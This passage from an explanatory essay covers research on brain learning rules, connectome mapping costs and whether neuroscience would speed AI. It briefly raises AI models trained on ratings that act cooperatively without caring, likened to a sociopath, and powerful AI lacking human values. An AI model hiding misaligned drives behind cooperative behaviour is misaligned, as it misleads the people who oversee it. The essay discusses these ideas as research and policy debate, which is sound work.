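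Wang and colleagues didn't need to know the mouse's learning rule to get these results. They set the network's weights by reducing the difference between its output and the recordings, and its internal units don't correspond to particular neurons or synapses. If two mice had learned by different rules but ended up with the same responses, the method would produce the same model for both. The model was accurate mainly because of the amount of data, and more recordings of the same kind would make it describe the trained visual cortex better.

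Researchers could study learning by fitting a model of this kind to the same mouse at several stages of training. They could then compare how the models predict each neuron would respond to thousands of stimuli that there wasn't time to show. This would give a far more detailed history of the changes than licking or a few test images can. The mice in this study had no task to learn, so their recordings can't provide that history.

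## Experiments that control neurons during learning

Recordings often fit several learning rules because the signals that might change a synapse rise and fall together. When a mouse earns a reward, the sending neuron may be active, the receiving neuron may fire and dopamine may arrive, all within a second. If the synapse then strengthens, any of these signals could be responsible. An experimenter can find out which by changing one signal and leaving the others alone.

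Teaching signals are even harder to identify, because the right signal for a neuron depends on how that neuron affects behaviour. The neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gives the example of piano lessons in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2026). He could record a student's brain and find changes that accompany better playing, but he wouldn't know which neurons to make more active to improve it further. A brain-machine interface like the one Portes and colleagues simulated solves this problem, because the experimenter decides how each neuron affects the reward.

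### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite effects

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave six mice control of a striped pattern on a screen. They reported the experiment in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in February 2026. In each mouse, the team chose eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, and randomly split them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. Activity in the P+ neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the P− neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water.

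With four neurons in each group, the signal that controls the pattern is:

y = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4 − (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/4

Here, a is the activity of a P+ neuron and b is the activity of a P− neuron. If y is 0.2 and the target is 1, the error is 0.8. One extra unit of activity raises y by 0.25 if it is in a P+ neuron and lowers y by 0.25 if it is in a P− neuron. Backpropagation would give each P+ neuron a signal of 0.8 · 0.25 = +0.2 and each P− neuron a signal of 0.8 · (−0.25) = −0.2. A broadcast signal would have the same value for all eight neurons.

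The team looked for such signals in the neurons' apical dendrites by imaging calcium at two points on each dendrite's main trunk, one near the cell body and one further out. The two points usually brightened together, so the team worked out how much the outer point normally brightens for a given brightening at the inner point. They treated any difference from that expected amount as the dendritic signal. For example, if the outer point normally brightens by 8 when the inner point brightens by 10, then an outer brightening of 9 counts as +1 and one of 7 as −1.

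The two groups had opposite patterns. These are the average dendritic signals, in standard deviations:

| | Pattern moving towards the target | Pattern moving away |
|---|---|---|
| P+ neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The gap between the groups is only about 0.15 standard deviations in each column. The reported p-values are below one in a million, but they are probably too low because the tests must include the same neurons on several days. Six mice with at most five neurons per group give at most 30 neurons of each kind, but the sample sizes are between 240 and 292. The better evidence is that all six mice showed the pattern. If each mouse had been equally likely to show the reverse, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

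The pattern moves towards the target when P+ neurons are unusually active, so a dendritic signal that only followed a neuron's own output could look like an error signal. The team's measure removes any linear relationship with activity near the cell body, and the result held among neurons that were equally active there in both conditions. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups had different visual preferences from the start.

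Over 14 days, the P+ neurons stayed about as active while the P− neurons became less active, as their opposite dendritic signals would suggest. This match between groups is weaker evidence than showing that the individual neurons with the strongest signals changed most. The neurons that were most active on the first day also declined most, so some of the change may have been a general reduction in activity.

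To test whether the dendritic signals were necessary, Francioni and colleagues used light in other mice to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− neurons disappeared, and the mice failed to learn:

| | Success, days 1–8 | Success, days 9–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal dendrites (6 mice) | 63% | 80% |
| Suppressed dendrites (apparently 4 mice) | 51% | 56% |

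Chance performance was 50 percent. The team set the target using activity recorded with the light on, so the suppressed mice did not start with a harder task. But the light also cut the rate of events near the cell bodies to about a fifth, so the mice may have failed because the circuit was too quiet to learn or to control the pattern, rather than because they lacked a teaching signal. A cleaner test would alter dendritic signals only in the P+ neurons, without changing how often those neurons fire.

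### Which theories gain

The results favour theories in which each neuron receives its own teaching signal. A broadcast of dopamine can't by itself produce opposite signals in neighbouring neurons unless those neurons respond to it differently. Broadcasts could still contribute, since other interface experiments have found that dopamine matters for this kind of learning.

The dendritic signals tracked whether the error was falling or rising instead of how large it was, which doesn't fit backpropagation in its usual form. Suppose the pattern is 60 degrees from the target and moving closer, then later 15 degrees from it and moving away. Backpropagation would give P+ neurons a positive signal both times, and a larger one the first time. The measured signal was relatively high the first time and relatively low the second. If a high signal simply made a neuron more active in future, it would push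 both groups of neurons the right way while the error fell and the wrong way while it rose. For the signal to teach the task, synapses would have to use it less directly. Francioni and colleagues leave open the possibility that it contributes to the neuron's immediate computation instead.

Neurons that had no direct control over the pattern also complicate the interpretation. Those whose activity resembled that of P+ neurons had dendritic signals similar to those of P+ neurons, and the same was true for P−. This might be correct credit assignment, if these neurons influence the controlling ones through their connections. The signals might also follow groups of neurons that tend to be active together, which would make them less precisely tailored than the main result suggests.

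Target propagation is another candidate. It gives each neuron a target level of activity, and synapses change to bring the neuron closer to that target. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, built a version in which the error appears in the dendrites as excitation from the layer above minus inhibition from nearby neurons:

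Δw = η · d · x

Here d is that difference, x is the sending neuron's activity, and the rule applies only while the receiving neuron is active. Suppose the excitation is 0.7 and the inhibition has learned to match it. Then d is 0 and the synapses don't change. If applying the correct answer to the output layer raises the excitation to 0.9, d becomes +0.2 and synapses from active inputs strengthen. The correct answer also raises the neuron's activity slightly, which passes the correction down to the next layer.

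Networks trained this way learned to recognise handwritten digits. The method worked with several rules for changing synapses, so even a complete record of the dendritic signals might not show which rule the synapses follow. When Galloni and colleagues blocked plasticity at the inputs to the dendrite-inhibiting neurons, the network performed poorly. The model therefore predicts that blocking plasticity at those inputs in a mouse would impair learning. Experimenters could test this prediction, which could help separate theories.

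### Finding where connections changed

Francioni and colleagues did not measure how synapses changed. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so by testing how neurons influenced one another before and after learning. Mice controlled the activity of a single neuron in the motor cortex to bring a water spout within reach, and they improved within 40 trials.

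The team first simulated two explanations. In one network, learning changed connections within the motor cortex, and in the other it changed only the inputs from elsewhere. Both networks learned the task, and in both the controlling neuron's activity changed much more than most other neurons' activity did. The team would therefore have had trouble distinguishing the explanations by recording activity alone. Stimulating neurons could distinguish them, because only changes within the motor cortex should alter how its neurons affect each other.

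In the mice, the team used light to activate 100 groups of ten neurons, about 20 times each, and repeated this after the next day's session. Neurons whose activity became more correlated during the task also came to influence each other more strongly. This supports the first explanation, although the correlation across some 82,000 pairings was only about 0.06. Connections may also drift from day to day without learning, which could produce the same relationship. The method also can't isolate single synapses, since one neuron may affect another through several intermediates. Daie and colleagues say that the shortage of direct measurements like these has made it hard to choose between theories of learning.

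### Triggering plasticity in the hippocampus

Experimenters have come closest to a formula for a mammalian learning rule in CA1, the area of the hippocampus that Sun and colleagues recorded. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Aaron Milstein and others in Jeffrey Magee's laboratory discovered how place cells can form, as The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* recounts. They were recording inside a neuron while a mouse ran laps on a treadmill. The neuron was silent for ten laps, then began to fire at one location on the eleventh.

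The change followed a plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in the neuron's dendrites. To test whether the plateau caused the change, the researchers injected current to trigger plateaus at places they had chosen. After about five laps of this, the neurons fired near those places without injected current. The experiments worked so well that Bittner suspected an error and asked a colleague to repeat them.

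The new firing began several seconds before the mouse reached the place where the plateau had occurred. Synapses that were active well before the plateau had therefore strengthened, even though the neuron was silent when they were active. Faster mice also developed wider place fields, by about the amount that a plasticity window of seconds predicts. A window reaching back 2.5 seconds covers 25 centimetres of track for a mouse running at 10 centimetres a second and 75 centimetres for one running at 30, whereas a Hebbian window of 20 milliseconds covers less than a centimetre at either speed.

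In slices of hippocampus, the team could set the timing exactly. Five pairings of synaptic input with a simultaneous plateau roughly tripled the strength of the synapses. The synapses still strengthened somewhat when the input came almost four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it. The researchers named this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

The plateau is the dendritic surge described earlier. A single plateau can strengthen synapses, and it acts as a teaching signal for one neuron. The eligibility trace seems to depend only on the sending neuron's activity, as in the fly's mushroom body.

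### Testing one term at a time

In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021), Milstein, Li and colleagues triggered plateaus at a new location in neurons that already had a place field. The field usually moved there, because inputs active near the plateau strengthened and those that had supported the old field weakened. The old inputs might have weakened because the receiving neuron had been firing in its old field (high activity y), or because their synapses were already strong (high strength w).

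Recordings could not separate these explanations because strong synapses make a neuron fire, so the team changed the neuron's voltage directly. They made eight silent neurons fire at about five spikes a second during the laps with plateaus, and the neurons' synapses still only strengthened. They also stopped five place cells from firing in their old fields, and the synapses there still weakened. The direction of change therefore did not depend on whether the receiving neuron was firing. Extreme suppression of the voltage did reduce strengthening, so the process probably needs some electrical change at the synapse itself.

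The team concluded that the synapse's current strength sets the direction, and proposed this formula:

dw/dt = (w_max − w) · k₊ · q₊ − w · k₋ · q₋

The terms q₊ and q₋ drive strengthening and weakening, respectively, and the constants k₊ and k₋ set their speeds. Both terms depend on how much the trace left by the synapse's input overlaps in time with a signal left by the plateau. Weakening needs less overlap than strengthening.

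To see the effect, set w_max to 1 and suppose that, over one plateau, the strengthening factor k₊ · q₊ adds up to 0.3 for an input active close to the plateau but only 0.02 for one active a few seconds away. Let the weakening factor be 0.1 for both. The approximate changes are:

| When the input is active | Weak synapse (w = 0.2) | Strong synapse (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the plateau | +0.22 | −0.06 |
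| A few seconds away | About 0 | −0.09 |

Repeated plateaus would move every synapse active around the same time towards a strength of 0.75, whether it began weak or strong. The rule therefore limits its own effects, unlike the plain Hebbian rule.

These experiments inferred synaptic changes from the neuron's voltage. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the synapses more directly, using light both to control neurons and to record their voltage. They activated single CA1 neurons for 0.3 seconds whenever a mouse reached a chosen place in a virtual environment. Across 32 neurons in eight mice, the firing rate just before that place increased from 1.7 to 8.6 spikes a second. Six of the ten neurons examined a day later still responded to the place.

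Tests on 14 of the neurons found no increase in excitability, but their response to input from areas CA2 and CA3 grew. Brief stimulation of those areas made CA1 neurons fire at 3.9 spikes a second before the procedure and 8.8 afterwards. When Fan and colleagues silenced CA2 and CA3 neurons on the opposite side of the brain during the procedure, plateaus still occurred but no new place-specific firing developed. The same CA1 neurons developed it once the silencing stopped. A small change in voltage remained after the silenced trials, perhaps because of inputs that the team had not blocked, and other synapses onto CA1 neurons may also change.

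Triggering plateaus in an experiment shows what they can do, but not how often the brain relies on them. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025) describes growing evidence that they are the main way place cells form in CA1. *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* (2025), however, reports that many place fields formed without the expected signs, and that strong activity resembling a plateau often produced no field. Both papers addressed the question with recordings of many neurons, since experiments on single neurons could not have settled it.

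The contrast with Hebbian timing may also be less sharp than it appears. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026) notes that the classic spike-timing rule came from widely spaced pairs of spikes and doesn't generally hold for realistic activity. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* that irregular firing can stretch the timing window to the timescale of behaviour. A long window alone is therefore weak evidence against a Hebbian rule. The voltage experiments are stronger evidence because they directly tested whether the receiving neuron's firing matters.

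### What maps and large recordings add

Small, targeted experiments have so far revealed more about learning rules than large maps have. Using 13 neurons, Milstein and colleagues rejected an explanation that depended on the receiving neuron's firing. The hundreds of millions of synapses in MICrONS are still compatible with Hebbian learning, backpropagation and several alternatives. The comparison is a little unfair, since the MICrONS mouse had no task to learn. But more synapses from the same animal would not have identified the learning rule, because a finished map shows only the combined effect of everything that influenced a synapse's size.

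The weakness of targeted experiments is their narrow scope. Nobody knows whether behavioural timescale plasticity operates outside CA1, according to *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (2026). Within CA1, it extends beyond responses to places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026) reports that triggering similar events in single neurons gave them new responses to odours. Testing one area and one type of synapse at a time would be very slow without some guide to where the important changes happen.

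Maps and large recordings can guide where researchers look. Francioni and colleagues had reason to examine apical dendrites because anatomists had found that feedback from other brain areas arrives there. Daie and colleagues tested hundreds of neurons and found the main changes in connections among neurons active before each trial began. They had expected the changes to involve neurons active just before the reward. An experiment that followed only the controlling neuron and its most obvious partners would probably have missed this.

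Anatomy can also test a learning rule that an experiment has suggested. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (2025) reports the size difference expected if plateaus strengthen synapses. The formula from Milstein and colleagues might also help explain why paired synapses in the rat hippocampus matched so closely, since differences in their starting strengths would gradually disappear under it.

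A wiring map could help locate the source of the dendritic signals in the interface experiment. Francioni and colleagues don't know whether these signals come from other cortical areas, neuromodulators or local circuits. Researchers could train a mouse on the task, preserve its brain and trace the inputs to the apical dendrites of its P+ and P− neurons. If different feedback axons supplied the two groups, researchers would know which axons to silence in other mice. If the same axons supplied both, the local inhibitory neurons would be a better place to look for the source of the opposite signals.

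## Whether brain data would help build more efficient AI

Suppose neuroscientists eventually find the exact learning rule at every synapse in the cortex. An engineer who wanted to build AI with it would still have a great deal to find out. The three-factor rule shows why:

dw/dt = e · M(t)

The architecture determines which neurons connect, and so which activity can leave a trace e at a given synapse. Something has to produce the teaching signal M and deliver it to the right synapses. A goal determines which events make M positive and which make it negative. The weight w needs a starting value. The procedure also has to run well on computer chips, which work very differently from neurons.

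### What a map could supply

| What the engineer needs | What a wiring map could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Cell types, recurring circuits and links between regions | Which of these features matter for learning |
| Teaching signals | The routes by which they could reach a synapse | When they arrive and what they represent |
| Goals | The neurons that feed reward and punishment signals | What makes those neurons fire |
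| Starting wiring | A newborn animal's wiring, if researchers map one | How genes produce that wiring |
| A form that suits chips | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Wiring maps are most informative about the brain's architecture. They can also provide partial information about teaching signals. In the cerebellum, for example, anatomy suggested that the climbing fibre carried the teaching signal, but Marr and Albus still disagreed about what the fibre did to the synapses.

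Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, puts more emphasis on the starting wiring. He argues that much of what animals can do comes from wiring their genes build before they learn anything, so the learning rule alone may improve AI less than hoped. For example, under the earlier error-correcting rule, which halves the remaining error on each pass, a weight that starts at 0 and has to reach 2 needs eight passes to get within 0.01, while one that starts at 1.9 needs only four. Someone who compared only the learners' speeds might think the second had a better rule, even though both use the same one.

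The genome is too small to list such wiring synapse by synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that recording every synapse in a human brain would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. The genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, almost three million times fewer. Genes must therefore encode compact rules for growing the starting wiring, and those rules would be more useful to an engineer than a finished diagram. Comparing brain maps of several newborn animals could help researchers find these rules, because features that recur across newborns probably come from the genes.

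DiCarlo, Ganguli, Zador and colleagues (2022) call for more investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which would measure how well AI matches animals at acting in the physical world. Innate wiring probably matters a lot for such skills, because evolution had a very long time to prepare animals for walking or avoiding predators. It is less likely to explain how people learn to program computers, which none of their distant ancestors did. In tests, fly wiring's advantage over rewired copies often shrank or disappeared when the comparison was fair, which is another reason for caution.

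### Copying only the essentials

Byrnes argues that AI doesn't need to reproduce everything in the table in full biological detail, which would be hopeless. If a brain circuit does something useful, he says, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code that does the same thing. The rhythm that drives the lobster's stomach depends on a complicated mixture of ion channels and synapses, but an engineer can produce a steady rhythm with a line of code. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument from artificial ears, which let people hear without simulating the tissue they replace.

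Reproducing only the brain's useful work could take far less hardware than simulating the brain in detail. The LessWrong memo estimates that a detailed simulation of one human brain, running in real time, would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If matching the brain's useful work takes only 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Byrnes used in his estimate of training costs, about 15 of these chips would be enough. That figure is uncertain, but even if it is ten times too low, about 150 chips would be enough.

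Fifteen server-grade graphics cards would use much more power than a brain. Flourish, a start-up that wants to cut AI's power use with brain-inspired models, says one such card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, 15 cards would draw about 9 kilowatts, which costs 90 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes reckons a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker, so he doesn't think AI has to match the brain's low power use.

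An algorithm taken from the brain might also need changes to run well on AI chips. Cortical neurons fire only a few spikes a second on average, so most synapses are idle at any moment, whereas AI chips work best when multiplying large tables of numbers with few zeros. Byrnes suspects that spikes may be a workaround for the slowness of biological cells. He gives a less than 10 percent chance that the first chip designed for a human-level, brain-like algorithm will use spikes.

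It is hard to tell which features of the brain are essential to copy. For example, synapses on a neuron's apical and basal dendrites seem to follow different learning rules. This difference could be an important part of the cortex's learning algorithm, or it could be a way around some limitation of living cells that computers don't have. A wiring map would look the same in both cases. A better test would be to compare artificial networks with and without the difference, which would need no new brain data once the two rules are known.

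### Where Byrnes thinks maps would help

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer. The learning parts include the cortex, which he thinks runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. If engineers understood that algorithm well enough to reproduce it, they could build very powerful AI. The steering parts are mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. They generate drives such as hunger and, in his view, provide the basis of human social feeling.

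He expects more wiring data to help only slightly with the cortex. In comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, he points out that a map is a snapshot of what an animal has learned, and that researchers have been examining the cortex in small studies for decades. If the same circuit repeats throughout the cortex, a laboratory with a modest grant can study one patch in detail, including its receptors and gene expression, and a map of the whole brain is unlikely to reveal anything about that circuit that such studies have missed.

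This argument depends on how uniform the cortex is, and Kawato and colleagues warned that its circuits vary from region to region. Finding two rules within one neuron doesn't count against Byrnes, because the same pair of rules might operate everywhere. But if regions learn in different ways, a thorough study of one patch won't show how the rest of the cortex learns, and large maps become more useful. Large maps might also be more useful if the important differences lie in the long connections between regions, which no small block of tissue contains.

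Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten more groups each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which groups connect to the circuits for reward or social behaviour, so that researchers could study those first. They would still need experiments to learn what each group does, because a wiring map doesn't show which cells are responsible for compassion, for example.

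Byrnes would like this work to come before anyone works out the cortical algorithm. He fears that engineers could otherwise build a powerful learner without knowing how to give it anything like human kindness. He and Marblestone agree about where to look, because the goals that a map of the steering regions might reveal are also part of a learning algorithm. But if Marblestone is right that these goals help explain why children learn so quickly, mapping them could speed up the development of powerful AI as well as make it safer. That would weaken Byrnes's case for mapping them first.

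### Reward circuits as a model for AI

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the brain to help with AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue aims that people want. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne think this shapes a model's behaviour but may leave its internal drives unchanged. They compare the result to a sociopath who acts cooperatively without caring about anyone. Mammals, by contrast, have several deep-brain circuits that send competing reward signals and push them towards bonding, parenting and play. No one has mapped all the reward circuits of any mammal, and the existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex don't include them.

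Their $150 million, five-year project would map five brains, chosen because the animals differ socially:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies

Circuits that all these animals share might be basic to mammalian motivation, and differences between them might explain why voles bond and mice don't. The project would invite alignment researchers to search the maps for circuits worth copying. Marblestone and Payne have an interest in the outcome. Marblestone co-founded the organisation that developed this funding model, and Payne leads E11 Bio, the non-profit behind the protein barcodes.

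The comparison is sensible, but with one brain from each species (two for mice), researchers can't tell a species difference from an individual one. The five animals also differ in many ways besides their social lives. Researchers would therefore need to test a candidate circuit in living animals, as they had to with the dopamine neurons of the fly's mushroom body.

Turning a confirmed circuit into a reward function for AI would be harder still. Byrnes, who says he played some part in creating the proposal, is much less sure that the steering regions contain simple principles than he is about the cortex. An instinct might have survived because it helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499. Engineers would then have no simple description of its purpose to copy. He also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which makes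 voles and mole-rats an uncertain guide.

Others doubt that alignment researchers need such a map. The LessWrong memo argues that language models have already absorbed a rich picture of human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview people or run experiments with them. But knowing what people value doesn't show how to make a system care about it, which is the problem Marblestone and Payne hope to learn about from reward circuits.

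### Whether emulation research would expose the algorithm

Some people fear that brain research could help AI developers too much. Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings, and so its behaviour. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a faithful emulation of a person could be very good for humanity, but argues that partial progress towards one is dangerous. Researchers would almost certainly learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they could reproduce a whole person, and AI companies could take those parts, fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning and produce something powerful that lacked human values.

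Flourish raised $500 million in 2026, and its long-term bet is that neuroscientists and AI researchers can together find the brain's "core algorithm", according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete emulation, but not about wiring maps. He argues that simulating a system's parts without understanding them is impractical, because even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the 1972 video game Pong transistor by transistor in real time. A frozen copy of a cortex would also contain mainly what an animal already knows. Language models can already apply existing knowledge very well, so the dangerous discovery would be how a brain works out something new. Another commenter says researchers can read every activation in a current AI model, yet this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence.

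According to the LessWrong memo, most emulation projects so far keep synaptic strengths fixed. The resulting emulations can reproduce activity over short periods but can't learn, so they reveal little about the learning algorithm. The essay replies that a copy of a person that lasts only a minute isn't much use, and that any project aiming for a useful one will have to work out how synapses change. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the risk comes mostly from the many plasticity experiments a serious emulation project would need, and much less from the map. The essay's writer gives some credence to the view that mapping alone might be beneficial, but thinks publishing a map would make partial emulations easier to build.

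### What MICrONS promised and delivered

In 2016 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched MICrONS, a large project to improve AI by mapping the cortex. The teams hoped to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms, including its learning rules, and use them to transform machine learning. The intended advances included systems that could learn from a single example.

MICrONS's main achievements have been in neuroscience. The Transmitter's *David A. Markowitz*, a profile of a neuroscientist who managed the programme, describes its public data site as one of the most actively used resources in the field. IARPA's investment in mapping tools also helped make the complete map of the fly's brain possible, according to The Transmitter's *Solving Intelligence Requires New Research and Funding Models* (2024). But MICrONS has not produced a new learning rule for AI developers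 or a widely used method for training AI. In the 2024 article, Markowitz called for a dedicated institution to study intelligence at scale, arguing that the existing research system wasn't built for the task.

Even one of the most relevant findings for AI was of little use to engineers. Ding and colleagues found that like-to-like connections helped an artificial network perform well, but the network had developed those connections by itself during ordinary training.

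MICrONS was a limited test of whether brain data would help build more efficient AI, because the mouse had no task to learn and the data were therefore poorly suited to finding a learning rule. The result is a reason not to expect better AI from more maps of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about what researchers might gain by recording and mapping animals as they learn.

So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse. Neural networks traced the neurons in MICrONS, and Jain and Lichtman expect AI to also simulate circuits and find subtle signs of psychiatric disease in wiring.

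### How much neuroscience speeds up AI

The LessWrong memo's average estimate is that neuroscience makes AI progress about 3 percent faster, which would save roughly three and a half months over ten years. Its modal (most likely) estimate is no speedup.

The method starts with a list of 20 major ideas in the history of deep learning. In the memo, neuroscience is rated a strong influence on two of them, the original concept of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It is rated a weak influence on five, including attention and a method of learning from predicted rewards, and no influence on the other 13, which include backpropagation and the transformer design behind today's language models. If each weak influence counts as half, neuroscience's share is 4.5 out of 20, or about 22 percent. This is close to the memo's generous estimate of 20 percent for the whole period.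 The memo's estimate is about 5 percent for the past 15 years and almost nothing for the last five.

Current spending levels are also evidence that neuroscience contributes little to AI. By the memo's figures, the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and $2–4 billion on neuroscience relevant to computation, about 2 percent as much. If neuroscience contributed far more than that share, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it.

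Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes the neuroscientist Sam Gershman on why brain data's contribution to AI might stay small. The problems engineers have to solve constrain the design of their algorithms more than facts about the brain do. Neuroscientists often find later that these algorithms make good models of the brain.

The memo allows for a rare breakthrough that a steady average would miss. Current methods might stop improving because they lack some fundamental idea, and neuroscience might be the quickest way to find it. If this has a 20 percent chance of happening in any decade and would save five years, the expected saving is 0.2 · 5 = 1 year per decade, a speed-up of about 10 percent. The memo calls those assumptions generous.

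These figures deserve only modest trust. They come from an appendix that the AI model Claude mostly wrote, although the memo's author says the ideas are all his own. Each step is simple enough to check, and one uses an inconsistent figure. To estimate the effect of a $100 million investment in emulation, the appendix puts relevant neuroscience spending at $1–2 billion a year, half the figure it used a few paragraphs earlier. It concludes that the investment would speed up AI by about 0.8 days for each year until human-level AI arrives. The earlier spending figure would give about half that, and both effects are tiny.

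The historical record is a more serious weakness because most of the 20 ideas appeared before anyone had large wiring maps or recordings of thousands of neurons. The low score may partly reflect how little neuroscientists could measure then. The spending comparison also assumes that AI companies can judge the value of slow basic research, although the memo includes some doubts about this.

Much of the disagreement is about whether progress in current AI methods will stall. Byrnes expects language models and their successors to level off before they transform the world, so he thinks an idea from the brain could be decisive. If they keep improving as quickly as they have, AI may match the brain's learning ability in a different way before neuroscientists explain it. Even someone who shares Byrnes's expectation has little reason to think most of the possible gain would come from wiring maps,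 because he thinks the missing algorithm is in the cortex, where he expects more maps to help least.

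## How many years the work may need

AI may learn as efficiently as a brain before neuroscientists can explain how brains do it. Which happens first depends partly on how long it takes to map a mammal's brain, identify its learning rules, and turn those rules into a way of training AI. These steps could finish many years apart. Most published schedules cover the mapping, because its cost is the easiest to estimate, so anyone who reads only those schedules could think the brain's learning algorithm is closer than it is.

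### Mapping a mouse brain by hand

The usual target for a whole-brain wiring map is the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons in about 500 cubic millimetres of brain. MICrONS mapped roughly one cubic millimetre in nine years, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). At that pace, a whole mouse brain would take about 4,500 years, but the pace is a poor guide because the nine years included developing methods that later projects can reuse.

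Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity, gives a more useful estimate. It recommends a whole mouse map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, which means 2033 to 2038. It also warns that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Over 15 years, that is:

100,000 / 15 ≈ 6,700 full-time proofreaders

Finishing in ten years would take 10,000 people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

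According to Maximilian Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Wellcome estimated that this proofreading would cost $7–21 billion and imaging only $200–300 million. The proofreading estimate works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year. Payne adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by software. On these figures, proofreading makes up 86 to 95 percent of the total, slightly less than the "more than 95 percent" he gives.

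Faster microscopes alone would save little money. In *Mapping the Brain's Wiring Diagram at Industrial Scale*, Kasthuri describes a new kind of electron microscopy that he says is over 300 times faster and cheaper than existing methods. But even if imaging became free, the cost of a mouse map would fall by less than 4 percent if people still had to proofread it by hand.

Nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to trace its wiring. The LessWrong memo on brain emulation reports that 20 microscopes scanned one in roughly four years, but this was a projection. Wellcome itself planned to run 20 electron microscopes continuously for about five years. The memo multiplies its figure by 2,400 to estimate the work for a human brain, so that estimate also depends on an untested plan.

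The figure of 100,000 person-years is very uncertain too. At 2,000 working hours a year, it allows just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons says one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. But Marblestone and Payne write of "hundreds of person years".

Part of the disagreement may be about how complete the map has to be. *Autoproof* (2025) calls ensuring that an entire reconstruction is correct intractable, so teams choose a level of completeness and stop there. A study of learning might not need the level that takes the most work. Researchers looking for the source of a teaching signal could correct only the axons that reach the relevant dendrites, but they would first have to know which dendrites those were.

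### How far automation has cut the work

Google's tracing system, PATHFINDER, joins fragments of neurons and checks whether the result has a realistic shape. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's figure to 1,250 person-years, or 125 people working for ten years.

He also gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which leads to a higher estimate. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres. If the speed refers to an hour of a proofreader's time, the whole brain would take:

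5 × 10¹¹ / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours ≈ 3,700 person-years

That is 370 people working for ten years. At Wellcome's cost per person-year, the two estimates range from about $90 million to $780 million. A large research institute could manage a project of that size, but very few organisations could hire 10,000 proofreaders.

Google's team measured the improvement on axons in one volume of mouse cortex, and other parts of the brain may be harder to trace. Januszewski and Jain say that adding artificial neurons to the training data has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate. They also say that checking and labelling the neurons in a map of a fly's brain still takes years of human effort. Google Research is helping to map 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain, in one of 11 projects in a $150 million programme from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

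E11 Bio's protein barcodes are meant to remove most of the remaining manual work. In December 2024, Payne predicted a mouse brain map within five years at a hundredth of the cost. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues reported the first full results in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (2025). In a piece of mouse hippocampus, barcodes let software trace neurons eight times as far before making an error. About 80 percent of the cells had a barcode unique within the sample.

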